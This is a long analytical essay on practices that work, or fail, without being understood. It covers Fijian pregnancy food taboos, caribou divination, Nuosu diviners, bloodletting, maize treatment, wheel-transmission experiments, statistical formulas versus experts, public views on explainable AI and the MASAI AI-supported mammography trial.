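Henrich and Henrich would have liked to compare women who keep the taboos with women who don't, but nearly everyone keeps them. They acknowledge that something else about pregnancy could lower the rate of poisoning. They reply that breastfeeding women crave fish and need more food, and still get poisoned less. This is a fair point, but breastfeeding women also have a lower rate of poisoning than pregnant women, even though they are freer to eat shark and turtle. Henrich and Henrich suggest that a woman's resistance to the toxins improves after she gives birth. Other possible explanations are that families give new mothers different food or that women remember these years differently.

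The match between the taboos and the dangerous species is more convincing than the poisoning rates. The five creatures are unlikely to have been picked by chance from 17 foods, and an ethnographer in the 1930s recorded a taboo on turtles and moray eels at the opposite end of Fiji, under the same local name. The study doesn't show how the taboos began. Someone could have noticed that these creatures made people ill and warned pregnant women not to eat them, and later generations could have kept the warning after forgetting the reason.

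Henrich and Henrich also looked at how women learn the taboos. Most named their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, almost a third named elders, and nearly a quarter named "wise women" whom the villages respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5% mentioned anything they had seen for themselves. This fits the theory that people copy respected elders, but Henrich and Henrich note in a footnote that the theory works only if the respected women have better ideas.

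Some women also avoid foods that are safe. About a fifth avoided the meat of land animals, nearly always pork. Others avoided freshwater eels, which aren't toxic but look to villagers very much like moray eels. The women who did so agreed with the village consensus on the other foods 87% of the time, compared with 93% for those who didn't, which suggests that they had received unclear advice and reasoned by analogy. A young woman who hears that both kinds of eel are forbidden can't tell which taboo protects her baby.

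### Pregnancy taboos in other places

Pregnancy taboos in Fiji mostly rule out dangerous foods, but researchers elsewhere often find taboos against nutritious ones. *Food-related taboos and misconceptions during pregnancy among rural communities* reports that women in southwest Ethiopia avoid milk, cheese, eggs, bananas, avocados, cabbage and pumpkin, most of which supply nutrients that pregnant women need. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites evidence that such taboos contribute to undernutrition in mothers and foetuses, and mentions Fiji as a contrast. *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study of a rural district in Ghana, notes that these prohibitions usually don't agree with medical advice about diet.

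The closest comparison with Fiji is a fishing community in Komodo District, Indonesia. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that breastfeeding women there avoid parrotfish, rabbitfish, sea urchins and shellfish, which they believe upset the child's stomach. Parrotfish and rabbitfish feed mainly on plants and algae, so they aren't the large predators in which ciguatera is most dangerous. Mothers also keep fish from infants and younger children. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child had none. As in Fiji, mothers teach the rules to their daughters, but here the rules may deprive small children of a good source of protein.

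Many of these women do have reasons. *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit* found that women in rural Cambodia gave their own health as the reason for avoiding 69% of the foods they avoided, and the baby's health for 21%. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that some women in the Eastern Cape, South Africa, thought they had seen the consequences of breaking a taboo, because they blamed ringworm in local children on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches. The researchers knew of no evidence for such a link. Ringworm is common enough in children that some of those who get it will have mothers who ate these foods, even if the foods don't cause it.

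One can still defend the Ethiopian taboos as useful. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a meta-analysis of reports from many societies, lists the reasons people give for avoiding particular foods. Miscarriage appears 30 times and having a big baby 25 times. Where no surgeon is available, a baby too large for the birth canal can kill the mother, so a rule that keeps mothers from eating rich food might save some lives, though it would also produce weaker babies. This is possible, but such explanations make the claim that taboos are beneficial very hard to refute, because a taboo on poisonous food can be said to protect the baby from poison and a taboo on nourishing food to protect the mother from a difficult birth. Testing whether a taboo helps or harms would require comparing births and deaths among women who do and don't follow it, which the Ethiopian studies did not do. *Food taboos and related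 misperceptions during pregnancy in Mekelle city* (Tela, Gebremariam and Beyene, 2020) says only that such taboos may have health benefits but can also have large drawbacks.

A taboo may also benefit someone other than the woman who obeys it. *Food taboos* describes peoples in Papua New Guinea who regard women as permanently sickly because they menstruate, and who forbid them fresh meat, juicy bananas and red forest fruit. This leaves those foods for other people to eat. The rule could easily last as long as the Fijian one, because the people who gain from it can enforce it.

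### Burnt bones and caribou

Omar Khayyam Moore first proposed that Naskapi hunters gained by following random cracks in a heated bone in *Divination: A New Perspective* (1957). Henrich took up the idea much later. *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019) compares the hunt to a game against an opponent trying to guess one's strategy.

A simple version of the game has two hunting grounds. If the hunters go to the first ground 80% of the time and the caribou learn this, the caribou will stay at the second, and the hunters will meet them only 20% of the time. If the hunters choose by tossing a coin, the caribou have no pattern to learn, and the hunters will meet them half the time.

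But a coin is ideal only if the two grounds are equally good. Suppose that a successful hunt brings in three animals at the first ground and one at the second, and that the hunters go to the first with probability $p$. They catch $3p$ animals on average if the caribou are at the first ground and $1-p$ if the caribou are at the second. If the caribou always settle where fewer of them die, the hunters do best when

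$$3p = 1-p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{1}{4},$$

which gives them 0.75 animals per hunt. A bone that picked each ground half the time would give them only 0.5. That is still better than always going to the richer ground, where they would soon catch nothing. So the bone could help without being the best possible guide, provided that caribou really learn where the hunters go, that the directions the hunters read in the cracks are close to random, and that the hunters obey them.

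Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination*, argued that the directions were not random and that the hunters' own preferences affected them. According to Henrich, a hunter had to hold the bone in a position fixed beforehand, which would leave less room for his preferences to affect the result. But someone still had to decide which cracks counted as a path and which spots counted as game, and an experienced hunter would have had his own opinion about where the caribou were. If he read that opinion into the bone, the ritual would have added very little to his usual habits.

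Another difficulty is the range of questions people put to oracles. The Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, a catalogue entry on an object from Quebec, notes that the Montagnais of Lake St. John, close relatives of the Naskapi, consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as hunting. Random answers would be no use in predicting the weather, which doesn't avoid people as hunted animals do. People may have kept divination because it helped with caribou and then applied it to everything else, but it seems at least as likely that they used it for hunting because they already trusted it for other things.

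Testing Moore's proposal would require records of what the bones indicated, where the hunters went, and what they caught with and without the ritual. Nobody seems to have kept such records while the practice was common. Moore's account of how the ritual could have worked is worth taking seriously as an explanation of how randomness can help a hunter. But it is much weaker evidence that this custom was beneficial than the chemistry of manioc is for the benefit of processing manioc.

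### Why people keep consulting diviners

Diviners among the Nuosu of southwest China also burn shoulder blades and read the cracks, though they use sheep bones and ask mainly about illness. In fieldwork reported in *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, Hong and Henrich (2025) found that clients wanted accurate information, consulted a second diviner if they doubted the first, and paid more for diviners with good reputations. They reject the common view in anthropology that such rituals are really about comfort, power or social harmony.

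In most diagnoses, the client rubs an egg over the patient's body, and the diviner breaks it into water and reads the bubbles to identify the ghost behind the illness. Clients can check the diviner's claims about symptoms, though not those about ghosts. Hong and Henrich recorded 23 sessions, and in 17 of them the diviner named symptoms, about two per session. Clients agreed with 46% of these on average. When commercial diviners described a client's family or home, clients agreed about 55% of the time.

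This track record is weak evidence for divination. Headaches are common, and diviners can adjust a wrong answer. If a client denied that a relative had lost a young child, the diviner might reply that a child who died in the womb counted too. Some clients may also have agreed out of politeness. A better test would be to read the same statements to other people and see how often they agreed. One sceptical young man came close to suggesting this when he complained "Who doesn't have red clothes!" about predictions that there would be red clothing in the house.

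In another ritual, the diviner looks for the cremated remains of a relative, which people believe can return to a house and make its occupants ill. The diviner throws a knife or points a long pole at a spot on the floor, then stays away while the family digs so that nobody can accuse him of planting anything. The family usually finds bits of charcoal, but people used to cook over wood fires on those floors, so there would be charcoal under most spots.

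The Nuosu read the cracks in a burnt sheep bone to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chicken will satisfy the ghost. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, report that a client who gets an unfavourable sign has to repeat the procedure until a favourable one appears. If the cracks are favourable half the time, the chance of at least one favourable sign in three attempts is 87.5%. So even if the first answer is random, most clients end up with permission to do something they were willing to do. This bears on Moore's proposal because it shows that a random device can stop randomizing once people are allowed to ask again, though the Naskapi may have followed stricter rules.

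In the same paper, Hong and Henrich examine why people overrate a method that doesn't work. Of 47 adults among the Yi, the wider ethnic group that includes the Nuosu, 83% thought that divination or magic worked more than half the time, and the average estimate was 64%. Their computer model represents each person's opinion with two numbers, $\alpha$ for evidence in favour and $\beta$ for evidence against, so that the person thinks the method works a share $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time. They gave the method a true success rate of 10%. When newcomers started with little bias in its favour, the population's average estimate settled at 11%. When newcomers started with a strong expectation that it worked, the average was 34%, and experience did not correct it because every new generation started with the same expectation.

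People also talk more about successes than failures. If a method works with probability $r$ and people keep quiet about a share $\theta$ of the failures, the share of successes in what others hear is

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)(1-\theta)}.$$

If half of all patients recover after a ritual, as they would have without it, and people don't mention 60% of the failures, 71% of the cases that listeners hear about will be successes. Listeners would overestimate how often patients recover. They would be more seriously wrong about the ritual's effect, because they have no comparison with patients who did nothing.

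Watching other people's behaviour can also mislead. A family that values a correct diagnosis at five times the diviner's fee has reason to pay if it thinks the chance of getting one is above 20%. Neighbours who see a respected family pay may conclude that the family is sure the diviner is right. When a patient doesn't recover, the Nuosu can blame the exorcism that followed the diagnosis, or the particular diviner, so failures rarely count against divination in general.

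People as careful as the Fijian mothers, relying on the same kinds of elders, could still preserve a useless practice. Hong, Slingerland and Henrich (2024), in *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking*, point out that rainmaking rites were probably entirely ineffective yet lasted, sometimes for millennia, in societies that kept written records. Some practices may be worse than useless. A sheep or goat for sacrifice can cost as much as 500 dollars, and Hong and Henrich report that patients who try traditional healing first often reach a doctor late, for example after appendicitis has become acute.

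### Bloodletting and maize

Bloodletting lasted just as long and did more damage. Healers in Europe and many other parts of the world drained blood from sick people for centuries. Hong writes in *Divination* that the treatment generally did little to help patients and more often than not harmed them. He cites a suggestion by Miton and colleagues that bloodletting appeals to people everywhere because we easily imagine illness as something bad inside the body that has to come out.

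European doctors justified bloodletting with an elaborate but wrong theory about the balance of fluids in the body. They lacked a comparison with patients who weren't bled. Most patients with a fever recover whether or not anyone bleeds them, so a doctor who bled everyone would have seen many recoveries. In 1835 the Paris physician Pierre Louis published counts of pneumonia patients bled at different stages of the illness. Of 41 bled in the first four days, 18 died (44%), and of 36 bled later, 9 died (25%). The groups were small and not quite alike, and Louis had no group that wasn't bled, so his figures couldn't show how much harm bleeding did. But they gave doctors a reason to doubt the treatment, which centuries of use had not done. Doctors still draw blood for a few conditions, such as an inherited excess of iron, where they know what it removes.

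Cooks in Mexico and Central America boil or soak maize with lime or wood ash. Henrich and Henrich explain that the alkali frees niacin, a vitamin the body can't otherwise get from maize, and improves the balance of amino acids. People who live mainly on untreated maize risk pellagra, which causes sores, diarrhoea and dementia and can be fatal. Europeans adopted the plant without the treatment, and pellagra became common among poor people in Spain and northern Italy. It later killed many thousands in the southern United States. Doctors there argued over whether infection or spoiled grain was the cause until Joseph Goldberger showed in the 1910s that it was poor diet. Chemists identified the missing vitamin only in 1937.

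Treating maize with lime may be the strongest case of a useful step whose value nobody understood. The chemistry is clear, and millions of people who left the step out suffered for it. But cooks may have kept using lime for the sake of the dough and got the niacin by accident. Lime also loosens the kernels' tough skin, makes them easier to grind, and helps the dough hold together, all of which cooks could notice in an afternoon.

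Solomon Katz and colleagues argued in 1974 that nutrition mattered, because the American societies that depended most on maize were the ones that treated it. This pattern would be expected if untreated maize made people ill, but people who eat maize every day also have the most grinding to do, so they would gain most from softer kernels. Either way, softening the kernels gave cooks a good reason to use lime, though the nutritional benefit mattered more to their health. Europeans who ground maize in mills had little need to soften it, and nobody knew then that lime also made it more nutritious.

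### Which cases people retell

The manioc and maize cases show that a practice can protect people who can't correctly explain how it works. One good case would be enough to show this, and objections about how the practices began don't affect it. People who cite these cases often also want to conclude that an unexplained custom is probably useful, but that depends on how many customs are like these.

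Suppose outsiders find 10,000 customs puzzling, and an author wants 20 examples with hidden benefits for a book. The author can choose from 3,000 if 30% of the customs have a hidden benefit, and still from 100 if only 1% do. The book might look the same either way, so a reader would learn almost nothing from it about which percentage is closer to the truth.

The same few examples recur. In introducing their Fijian study, Henrich and Henrich mention maize, cassava and the use of spices to kill germs in meat, which are all striking because science has found a good reason for something that looked arbitrary. An example can also stay popular after it has been criticized. When Vollweiler and Sanchez criticized Moore's article, 26 years after it appeared, they noted that editors had reprinted it many times and introductory textbooks had discussed it at length. Sixteen years later, *Magic, Innovation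 and Decision Making* (Barrett and Doughty, 1999) still presented it as a classic to readers interested in innovation in government.

Researchers can also select for harmful practices. Two of the Ethiopian studies have "misconceptions" or "misperceptions" in their titles, and public health workers have more reason to study a taboo on eating eggs than one on eating a poisonous plant. Bloodletting is famous because it failed so badly. Anthropologists and doctors are less likely to study customs that did moderate good or harm, and customs that destroyed the people who followed them may have left no trace.

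The Fijian study partly avoids this problem because it used a fixed list of foods and reported the pointless taboos along with the useful ones. But Henrich and Henrich chose the subject because they suspected that fish poisoning was a serious threat there. To estimate how often unexplained customs help, researchers would have to draw them at random from a large collection of ethnographic records, decide beforehand what would count as a benefit, and measure it in each place. That would be slow and expensive, and it is too late for many customs because people no longer follow them.

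## Experiments and surveys on acting without understanding

In a study published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve over generations without anyone understanding why, as Henrich and others believe happened with bows and kayaks. Nobody can observe how cooks improved the manioc recipe in the past, so the researchers asked people in Lille, France, to improve an unfamiliar device, a wheel that rolls down a sloping track, and tested what they understood at each stage.

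### A wheel that gets faster

The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were $12^4 = 20{,}736$ possible arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights, and the student saw how fast the wheel covered about a metre of track. After five tries, the next student took over, saw the last two arrangements with their speeds, and also had five tries. There were 14 chains of five students, who earned more if their own wheels and the next student's were fast.

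Two properties determine the speed. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to spin, and a wheel whose centre of mass is above and ahead of the axle gets a better start. But moving a weight outwards to improve the start makes the wheel harder to spin. To measure understanding, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast.

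The final wheels of the first students in each chain averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and those of the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel travels about 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. The average test score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

Random guessing among three answers would score 3.3, so the students understood a little. They also didn't search at random, since their wheels tended to be either balanced or weighted towards the top and front. Physics lessons didn't help much. Rachel Kendal of Durham University, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noted that even students of physics or engineering did not find the task intuitive. The estimated change in understanding is fairly imprecise,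 and a gain of a quarter of a point per student, or one point over the whole chain, would still fit the data.

The experiment also did not compare chains with one student making all 25 tries. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) doubt that it is fair to require a chain to beat a lone learner given the same total time, because a chain passes on only some of what its members tried, and a lone learner may lose interest. The Lille result is that improvement can pass from person to person, not that a chain outperforms one student given as many tries.

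### How inherited theories narrow the search

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what makes the wheel fast and passed it on. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 6 got one covering both, and 18 got an irrelevant one. These chains improved about as quickly as the others.

The theories changed what people tried. Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. On the test, they did better than students without a theory on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. Some students without a theory happened to try only balanced wheels, and they had the same gap in their knowledge as students given the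 axle theory. This suggests that students with a theory learned less about the other principle because they didn't try the wheels that would have taught it to them.

With only two principles to learn, the gain and the loss cancelled out. The Lille researchers expect a larger loss for something like a bow, where many more features matter, but they didn't test this.

In a later experiment, reported in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) gave people theories that ranged from accurate to misleading. Accurate and misleading theories both limited the alternatives people considered. The researchers also describe how early designers of aircraft gas turbines attached the blades at a point that made the disc holding them overheat, so engineers had to build the disc from a heavy, expensive and less reliable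 steel. For many years, no one noticed that the design was poor.

These findings somewhat weaken the case for passing on reasons. An apprentice who has learned what the sinew on an arrow is for may be less likely to notice its other effects.

### Replications in Lyon and Gothenburg

A research group in Lyon suspected that the Lille test had failed to measure some of the students' learning. One of its members explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was never the right answer. Students who assumed that the three answers were correct equally often could have lost about a third of their marks by choosing it. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that took the tests without ever using the wheel.

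With these changes, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) found that understanding rose along with speed (*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*). They concluded that people need technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, to make good use of what they inherit. The group reported the same pattern in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, where participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them.

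Speed and understanding could rise together even if understanding didn't make the wheels faster. Someone who inherits a fast wheel has a better example to learn from, so faster wheels may have improved understanding.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Six chains followed the Lille version with written theories. In another six, the experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked. In the remaining six chains, people passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. These changes made little difference. Wheels got faster along the chains, as in Lille, while scores on the ten-pair test rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. But the researchers also marked the written theories from 0 to 4, and these marks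 rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels.

Högberg and colleagues conclude that the design of the ten-pair test was flawed, because people practise building wheels and are then tested on comparing pictures of them. They think the experiment as a whole records behaviour and can't reveal the thinking behind it. They also doubt that much can be learned from it about the distant past. Ancient bow makers handled their materials and depended on the results for food, whereas these participants moved sliders on a screen, and some were surprised to learn that there was a real wheel in front of them.

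Their complaint about the test seems fair, but their own measure also has a problem. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read somebody else's theory, so later theories may have been better partly because people copied good sentences. Speed also rose along the chain, so speed and the quality of theories would tend to rise together even if neither affected the other. The researchers stopped recruiting once extra participants no longer changed how their results compared with the earlier ones, which makes the agreement with Lille a little less impressive.

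### Improvement with nothing to understand

Wheels got faster in all three cities, but understanding appeared to grow only under some of the researchers' measures. None of the three experiments could show whether the improvement required understanding, because all participants were free to think about the wheel.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex studied 900 participants in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*. One group adjusted a simulated wheel. A second group moved four abstract sliders and earned exactly what the matching wheel would have paid. For a third group, the computer assigned each slider setting a fixed, random payment, so there was no pattern to learn. Payments in the third group still rose along the chains of participants, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the maximum was 40 pence.

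People can improve their results just by keeping whatever has paid well. If payments were spread evenly between 0 and 40 pence, the best of five random settings would pay about 33 pence on average, and the best of ten about 36. A chain that kept its best setting would therefore improve, though more and more slowly.

People did better when there was a pattern to learn. In the first experiment, people with abstract sliders earned about 11 pence more per try if the sliders followed the wheel's physics. Part of this difference was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. A second experiment removed this advantage, and the difference was about 4 pence, mostly from the first three generations. Knowing that the task involved a wheel didn't help any further. Causal reasoning seems to have sped up the early progress without being necessary for it.

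This makes Henrich's account believable for devices whose performance people can see. Saral and colleagues also cite interviews with Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who seem to have a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient. But every wheel in these experiments received an exact score within moments, and if the students had never seen their wheels' speeds, they would have had no basis for selecting among them. A cook who shortens the soaking of her manioc gets no such score.

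### Skills that nobody can put into words

Feedback also matters for skills that experts can't explain. In *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge*, Miton and DeDeo (2022) use a mathematical model to explain how such skills can pass from teacher to pupil. They treat a style of horse riding, for example, as a long list of small choices, such as whether to raise or lower the hands when the horse does a certain thing. The rider can feel which choices fit together comfortably and which clash. In the model, a teacher who corrects only about a tenth of the choices can pass on the whole style, because the pupil adjusts the rest until nothing clashes.

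Miton and DeDeo's model predicts that some pupils will become nearly perfect while others with the same teacher will be disastrously bad, but they didn't test this on real pupils. In the model, pupils rely on a steady supply of signals from the horse instead of reasons. Many professionals whose judgement people trust, such as psychiatrists and admissions tutors, get far less feedback of this kind.

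### Simple formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, covers 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63 of them, the expert was clearly better in 8, and there was little difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In most of the eight studies where the experts did better, they had more information than the formula used. Experts who had interview material did especially badly against the formulas.

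Robyn Dawes found that the formulas worked even without good weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares several ways of combining the same facts about a person. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

| What people tried to predict | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
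|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The weights were random except for their sign, which was set so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. A formula that copied the judges' habits also beat the judges, presumably because it applied those habits consistently. The last row somewhat exaggerates the judges' failure, because they were an admissions committee and nobody could observe how the applicants they rejected would have done.

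Crude weights work because the facts in such formulas usually point the same way. Suppose that two test scores, on the same scale, have a correlation $r$ with each other, and that the ideal formula gives them weights $a$ and $b$. The correlation between the ideal formula's scores and those of a formula with equal weights is

$$\frac{(a+b)\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2rab}}.$$

If the first test should count twice as much as the second and $r = 0.5$, this comes to 0.98, so equal weights would rank people in almost the same order.

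A formula with equal weights is transparent, but an admissions officer who uses one has no reason for counting grades exactly as much as test scores, except that the results are good. The experts could give reasons for each judgement, but they were usually no more accurate than such formulas, and often less accurate. Being able to give reasons is therefore poor evidence of accuracy in these fields.

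Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

### When a simple rule beats a complicated one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person using the heuristic "take-the-best" checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is a national capital or has a major football team, and decides by the first clue on which the cities differ. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 sets of real data. Regression did slightly better on the data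 used to fit it, with 77% correct against 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain this in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) by splitting the average error of a prediction into parts:

$$\text{squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

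Bias is the error that remains no matter how much data there are, because the rule is too simple or has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the rule to chance features of a particular sample. A simple rule has more bias, but it has less variance because there is little in it to adjust. It tends to do better than a complex rule when data are scarce and the world is hard to predict, but it loses this advantage as data accumulate.

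Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio with the rule of dividing one's money equally among the available assets, and found that none consistently beat it across seven sets of data. They estimated that the standard method of optimising a portfolio of 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of past prices to outperform equal division. So someone who follows the equal rule because it has always worked can be acting sensibly. But its past success doesn't show them when to stop following it, which a reader of Gigerenzer would know.

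### Firefighters and stock pickers

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if it meets two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with adequate feedback. They added that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

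Klein tells of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his escape to extrasensory perception, which makes him a little like Norman, the clairvoyant with no evidence of his gift. Klein questioned him and found that the living room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

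Firefighters meet the conditions fairly well. Fires obey physical laws, and a commander who sprays water on one sees within minutes whether it is dying down. The lieutenant had also been to many house fires, so he could notice when one behaved strangely without knowing what was wrong. The story is weaker evidence than the conditions, since people remember evacuations that saved lives better than unnecessary ones. A commander who learned the job in older houses may also be too slow to leave a newer one, where lightweight floor beams can give way much sooner.

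A stock picker also has long practice and sees the results every day. The trouble is regularity. If a cue reliably showed that a share was about to rise, other investors would buy it and the price would go up before most people could profit. Feedback from such a market is quick but teaches very little. Imagine a stock picker who really does beat the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, with results that vary by about 10 points from year to year. By the same arithmetic that a hospital would use to compare two surgeons, it would take

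$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 10}{2}\right)^2 = 196 \text{ years}$$

to have an 80% chance of detecting this skill. Meanwhile, if 1,000 people with no skill each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one of them would do so ten years in a row, and would probably feel very sure of his intuition.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes examining eight years of results for 25 advisers at an investment firm that based bonuses on those results. He compared the advisers' rankings for every pair of years and found an average correlation of 0.01, which meant the firm had been rewarding luck.

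Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for recognising typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

### Whether the public prefers accuracy or explanations

Surveys show that people want explanations when they don't have to give up anything in return. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 people in the UK what would make them more comfortable with AI, and choosing an answer did not mean accepting less accuracy. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 65% chose clear procedures for appealing against a decision and 61% chose more information about how AI systems make decisions about them.

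An earlier survey by the same institutes, published in 2023, did ask about the trade-off. Of 4,010 adults in Britain, only 10% said that making the most accurate decision mattered more than explaining it. Another 26% sometimes wanted an explanation, and 22% always wanted one, even if it made decisions less accurate. A further 31% thought humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

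*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence before they vote. In each, 18 people spent five days considering three imaginary systems. One was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully, one was 85% accurate and explained them partly, and one was 95% accurate and gave no explanation. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme. Some wanted rejected applicants to learn how to do better next time.

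Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, but *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports similar results from seven studies with 2,475 participants. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people cared most about understanding an AI's decisions when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, but in those cases they were also most willing to sacrifice understanding for accuracy.

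The results differ partly because the questions did. The survey of 4,010 people asked about AI decisions in general and offered a human decision-maker as an alternative. The jurors knew that the system with full explanations would be wrong 25 times in 100 and the one without explanations 5 times. People can give up accuracy much more easily when nobody has told them how many patients that would affect.

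People also don't always choose what would serve them best. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, published as *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants earned more for accurate forecasts and could rely on either a statistical model or a human. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human, and this preference cost them money.

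So a majority's preference can't show that a procedure deserves belief. The jurors accepted that the opaque system was 95% accurate, just as Hinton's patient has to accept the surgeon's cure rate, and their votes couldn't make the figure true. Preferences matter more in deciding what a hospital should offer. If most stroke patients would choose the accurate system, that is a good reason to make it available, but a patient can reasonably prefer the explained one, and the majority's choice gives her no reason to change her mind.

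## Trials and field records of opaque machine learning systems

The citizens' jurors had to imagine an opaque system with a given accuracy. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers measured how a real one performs in breast cancer screening. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI is the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

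### Breast screening with fewer readings

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when an AI system analysed the scans first. The system sent each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted anything suspicious. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

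The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 were excluded, the AI group had 53,043 women and the group with ordinary double reading had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed, and others grew after the scan.

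| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI procedure non-inferior if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly met that standard. ecancer reported that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the confidence interval includes no change. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11.

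The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, is less likely to be chance. But it is harder to interpret, because sensitivity rises whether or not women benefit from having the extra cancers found. The published rates work out to about 338 cancers found by screening with AI and 262 without it, which agrees with the 29% increase in detection that ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* cites from an earlier analysis. AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval. Since the groups should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, most of the extra ones probably wouldn't have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have made the woman ill, in which case she had treatment she didn't need.

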